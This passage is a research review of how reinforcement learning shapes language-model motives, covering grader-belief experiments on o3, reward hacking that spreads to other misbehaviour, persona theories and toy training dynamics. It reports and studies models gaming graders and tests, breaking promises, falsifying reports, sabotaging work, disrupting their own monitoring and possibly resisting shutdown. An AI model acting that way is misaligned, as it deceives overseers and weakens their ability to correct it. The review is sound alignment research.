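Concern for others that depends on assortment can survive selection even when it is hidden, but it may extend only to certain partners. Alger and Weibull consider a population divided into groups, where new values arise in one group at a time. If agents can tell which group a partner belongs to, the stable degree of morality is positive towards members of their own group and zero towards everyone else. The same person might be generous within the family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market.

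Assortment is unlikely to be the whole explanation of human concern for others. Akdeniz and colleagues point out that human morality extends to people whose relatedness to us is 0, and they call the evidence from comparing species "mixed at best". Humans seem to be the only species with morality, yet their groups are not unusual in how closely members are related. Humans are also especially good at working out what others want, which fits poorly with a theory that assumes preferences are hidden.

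### When conditions change

An agent that cares about others may keep helping after helping stops benefiting it. This makes its help more dependable, but it also lets selection act against the agent. Suppose agents evolved with k = 0.5 and their degree of assortment then fell to 0.2. They would keep helping each other and each get a payoff of 2, but a rare non-helper would now meet a helper 80% of the time and average 2.4, so non-helpers would spread if selection continued.

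Concern for others is more robust to changes in incentives than to changes in who meets whom. In Alger and Weibull's model, paying people to do the right thing alters their behaviour but not the stable value of k, as long as partners still meet in the same way. Agents might therefore help less while helping requires a greater sacrifice, without evolving to care less about others.

If selection stops, it no longer penalises concern for others, but it also can't restore that concern if it weakens. Trained agents may be in this position after deployment.

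Training might also turn instrumental cooperation into concern for others as an end in itself, by the process that Redwood Research thinks could turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker. An agent that helped for some further purpose might stop checking whether helping served that purpose, and go on wanting to help. This would be most likely if helping was rewarded in every training situation and checking took effort. The same process could also leave only a habit of acting helpfully, with no concern behind it. If some situations rewarded the agent for withholding help, training would preserve its ability to tell when helping is rewarded.

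## What motives training leaves in language models

A language model that helps its users might care about them, have a habit of helping, or want a high score, and watching it on familiar tasks will not reveal which. Researchers can learn more by changing something that would affect the model's behaviour under only one of these motives. They can also check whether behaviour learned in one kind of task spreads to others, and what the model was like before reinforcement learning.

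### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. A reward-seeking model should behave differently once it believes that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) based a measurement on this prediction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's grader gave higher scores to one style of Python code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy used the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy used it in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. The gap would be negative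 if the copies followed the leadership.

Without the opposing preference, a model that adopted the grader's style might have inferred that people liked that style too. The researchers put the preferences in documents instead of the prompt because a model can recognise that it is being tested when the prompt states them. In one case, a model chose the users' favourite style because it expected graders to reward that choice.

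To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified the party each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the model it started from already did.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set any two of those other parties against each other, how strongly the versions favored one over the other changed much less over the run, so the rise is unlikely to come simply from later versions absorbing the documents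 better. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each condition, the leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
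|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before seeing any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It may already have assumed that finishing was what counted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

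These results are good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. A model that kept promises out of concern for the supervisor would have had little reason to respond to those beliefs. But the method can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants approval to protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers.

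The evidence about o3 also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. A model might also fail to recall the documents during a task, so it could seek reward without showing a gap. One attempt to find a similar increase in an open model failed.

Research on Claude Fable 5 supports the idea that training could select for attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader inside the model, and that suppressing it lowered the model's reward in training. Representing the grader therefore seems to have helped the model earn reward.

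### Rewarding beneficial traits

Reward can also strengthen behaviour that looks like concern for people. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far such behaviour would spread. They used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had its own grading criteria.

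In one conversation, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for a visitor, a change that requires new software. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances. It might update a few robots that are charging, with a plan to reverse the change if anything goes wrong.

These conversations replaced 5% of the usual data in a reinforcement-learning run. Compared with a baseline that received the same amount of training on the usual data alone, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety, honesty and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

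Training on one area also improved results in others. A model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests that had nothing to do with health. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the reverse experiment, a model whose 5% excluded health and science still improved on health tests.

The researchers also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. On ten representative tests, this model did not improve significantly, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore came from what was rewarded, as the breeding view would predict.

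Some of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13% to 24% of answers on safety tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The new behaviour also held up fairly well when a prompt pushed against it. On five health and mental-health tests, the baseline averaged 0.395 and the new model 0.455. When a prompt told them to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's score fell to 0.144 and the new model's to about 0.336. A prompt that asked for a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the new model still responded to prompts.

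Next, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. On a test of broader misbehaviour, the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. This comparison is less informative because the second model had received no reinforcement learning, and any long run of reinforcement learning might have made behaviour harder to change.

None of this shows that the model cares about anyone. A reward-seeker could learn that graders prefer honest and careful answers, apply that belief in new areas, and improve in the same way. The model did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real usage data, which is some evidence against this explanation because those tests should look less like evaluations, but its average gain on them was only 3.6 percentage points. The model might also have acquired a broad habit of answering carefully without wanting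 anything for its users.

The method used on o3 could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could teach some copies of the model that graders reward pleasing falsehoods while users want the truth, and teach others the reverse. A model motivated to keep its users well informed should stay honest in both cases.

### When learning to cheat spreads

Bad behaviour can spread from one task to others too. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on some of the company's own coding tasks, whose flaws let a model earn reward without solving the problem. The models had already learned about these flaws from documents or prompts. Once they started to cheat, they also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users. The coding tasks had not rewarded this other misbehaviour, so selection for cheating cannot by itself explain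 why it increased.

Jagadeesh and colleagues describe evidence that cheating during training is less likely to lead to later misbehaviour if the model's instructions asked for it. The cheating earns reward in either case, but cheating on request gives the model no evidence that it has a bad character.

Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes experiments with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models usually learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the worst run, the model misbehaved about 15% of the time, averaged across several tests. It tried to frame a colleague in 71% of trials on one test but disrupted its own monitoring in only 3% on another.

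Some of the misbehaviour may have come from the documents the models were trained on rather than from reward. Two of the four models became significantly worse after training on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Most of the decline in cooperation during post-training likewise appeared during imitation training, before training on preferences or reward. Golechha and colleagues also found that telling one cheating model it was under evaluation reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to act ethically. A reward-seeker would be expected to respond this way, but the effect was small and they are not confident in it.

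Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that cheating essentially did not spread to wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models, on a wide range of flawed coding tasks without first teaching them about the flaws. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But their scores for wider misbehaviour stayed close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Telling GPT-OSS during part of its training that cheating was a sign of a "broken, misaligned model" made no difference to its scores.

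The trained models often cheated on new tasks that resembled those they were trained on, but elsewhere they often missed simple opportunities to cheat because they did not look for them. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and perhaps a slight drive to use them. In Mallen's terms, this is closer to a patchwork than a reward-seeker. The result does not fit easily with the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking, although longer training or more kinds of task might have produced a more general drive.

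However, reward-seeking increased in two cheating models that Redwood Research had trained from the same starting models. On one coding style, Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS 120B, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat may therefore make a model more attentive to graders without making it hostile to people.

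Similar training can also affect models differently. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned to cheat from examples and then faced new kinds of flaw. GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models cheated more only when asked.

### Characters learned from human text

One explanation for these patterns is that models take their motives from characters in their training text. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe one version of this idea, the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. In this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters during pretraining. Post-training then brings out one of them, a helpful assistant, and refines its traits.

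On this view, training changes how the model represents its own character. In human text, people who cheat at work are probably more likely to lie about other things. Rewarding a model for cheating could therefore bring out a dishonest character, with other traits that nobody rewarded. Rewarding careful health advice could bring out a conscientious character that also refuses to cheat at coding. This would also explain why giving a model permission to cheat limits the damage, since a character that follows instructions need not be dishonest.

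Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to toxic characters. Strengthening these patterns makes the models misbehave in many areas, and strengthening patterns associated with a helpful assistant can reverse the effect.

Scores on different safety tests tend to rise and fall together, but only weakly. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between tests. A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. If each model had one consistent character, the tests would probably agree more closely. Much of a model's behaviour seems to depend on the situation.

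The weak replications also fit poorly with the simplest version of the explanation. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models may associate cheating less strongly with immorality, or have a weaker sense of who they are. But Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated even when their instructions called cheating wrong, and still did not become broadly misaligned. Both models were capable of becoming misaligned, since they can do so when they learn from harmful examples instead of reward.

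Selection by reward can strengthen some of the motives that a model learned from human characters in pretraining. Even reward-seeking could begin this way, since many people write what they think an examiner wants. But pretraining alone does not explain why o3's attention to the grader increased during reinforcement learning.

### How the starting point can decide between motives

Geodesic, a research group that studies how early training shapes models' later behaviour, uses a toy model of standard policy-gradient training to show how one motive's early lead over another can grow when both always earn the same reward.

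Suppose a model acts from a wish to help in 20% of its attempts at a task and from a wish for reward in 10%. Both motives always succeed and earn a reward of 1. The other 70% of attempts come from motives that always fail and earn 0. Let a be the share of attempts that come from the wish to help and b the share from the wish for reward. In the toy model, the logarithm of the ratio between them changes at this rate:

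(a − b) × (1 − average reward)

The first factor appears because training adjusts a motive more when the model acts on it more often. The second appears because success stands out only while some attempts still fail. Both factors are positive here, so the ratio of the more common motive to the less common one grows. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, the wish to help drives about 92% of attempts and the wish for reward about 7%. The ratio has then grown from 2 to about 14, whereas under the replicator equation it would have stayed at 2.

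If the wish for reward had started out more common, the same process would have made it dominant, and the model would have performed identically in training. Real training uses a limited sample of attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with equal shares of two successful behaviours often ended with one of them dominant.

Making helpful motives common at the start of training offers less protection if a competing motive earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of tasks honestly but can always succeed by cheating. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to solve tasks honestly, but with enough further training it comes to cheat instead. Developers would therefore still need to fix flaws in the grading, even with this start.

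Geodesic also mentions that training could favour honest motives, because a schemer may sometimes act on its real goal and lose reward. Honest motives that never cause such lapses would then earn slightly more reward, and could become more common than scheming even if they started out rare.

Several studies from 2026 test parts of this picture. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" used patterns that the researchers had planted. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a similar idea on ordinary behaviours in a large model. If p is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, the logarithm of its odds grows at a rate of about:

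2 × k × g × p(1 − p)

Here g measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, and k is a constant that depends on how the company trains its models. Under this formula, a behaviour that appears in 10% of attempts grows about nine times as fast as an equally well-rewarded one that appears in 1%. If g is zero, the behaviour stays as common as it was at the start.

Reflection AI estimated k from a single run and measured the other quantities before training began. The formula then predicted whether misbehaviours would spread or decline under different rewards. A related formula predicted how much reward would rise in each of 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler prediction, based on the model's best results in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46.

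The company also had to train some good behaviour into its model before it could reward that behaviour. The model rarely responded "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer, so developers first trained it on examples of that response. Reinforcement learning then made the model better at choosing when to decline to answer.

This is strong evidence that starting points matter for visible behaviour, but researchers cannot measure how common a hidden motive is before training in the same way. If a motive has no effect on reward, the formula implies only that training will leave it as common as it was.

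Brown and Young found similar effects in much simpler agents, which they trained to reach one object in a maze and then another. The agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage. When both objects were crosses of different colours, for example, the agents came to value crosses more strongly and learned less about the new colour. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing.

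However, motives learned early in training may not last. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that training can suddenly replace an agent's way of solving tasks instead of refining it. A helpful motive might survive many small updates and then disappear in one of these sudden changes.

### Predictions about self-preservation and care

These explanations lead to different expectations about how a model will treat its own survival and the people it works with.

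| Explanation | Self-preservation | Care for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward favours reward-seeking** | Appears where surviving brings reward, and may grow with more reinforcement learning | Helpful behaviour lasts while the model thinks a grader rewards it |
| **Motives come from human characters** | Can appear before reinforcement learning, and depends on the character | Spreads to areas training never covered, but another character may lack it |
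| **The starting point decides between equally rewarded motives** | Persists if it was common at the start and does not reduce reward | Persists if it was common at the start and no rival motive earns more |

The evidence on care is mixed. The wide spread of beneficial behaviour from health conversations fits the idea of a general character, and so does the damage done by a prompt that calls up a bad adviser. The late version of o3 fits the first row better, because its honesty changed with its beliefs about the grader. The models were also trained differently, as the o3 run included no safety training, while Jagadeesh and colleagues directly rewarded good conduct.

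Self-preservation could also arise in a model that has neither a human character nor a wish for reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* suggests that many successful strategies involve gaining resources or control. For an agent trained in a wide range of environments, a general tendency to seek resources or control might be simpler to learn than a separate strategy for each environment. More varied training would then make this tendency more likely, even in an agent with no fear of being switched off.

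Researchers could test these explanations by teaching some copies of a model that graders reward accepting shutdown, and other copies that graders reward resisting it. If the copies resisted only when they thought resistance would be rewarded, reward-seeking would be the best explanation. If they resisted in both cases, the cause would more likely be a human character, a learned habit or another goal that shutdown would block. Repeating the test on versions saved before and after reinforcement learning would help show whether reward had created the resistance or only strengthened it.
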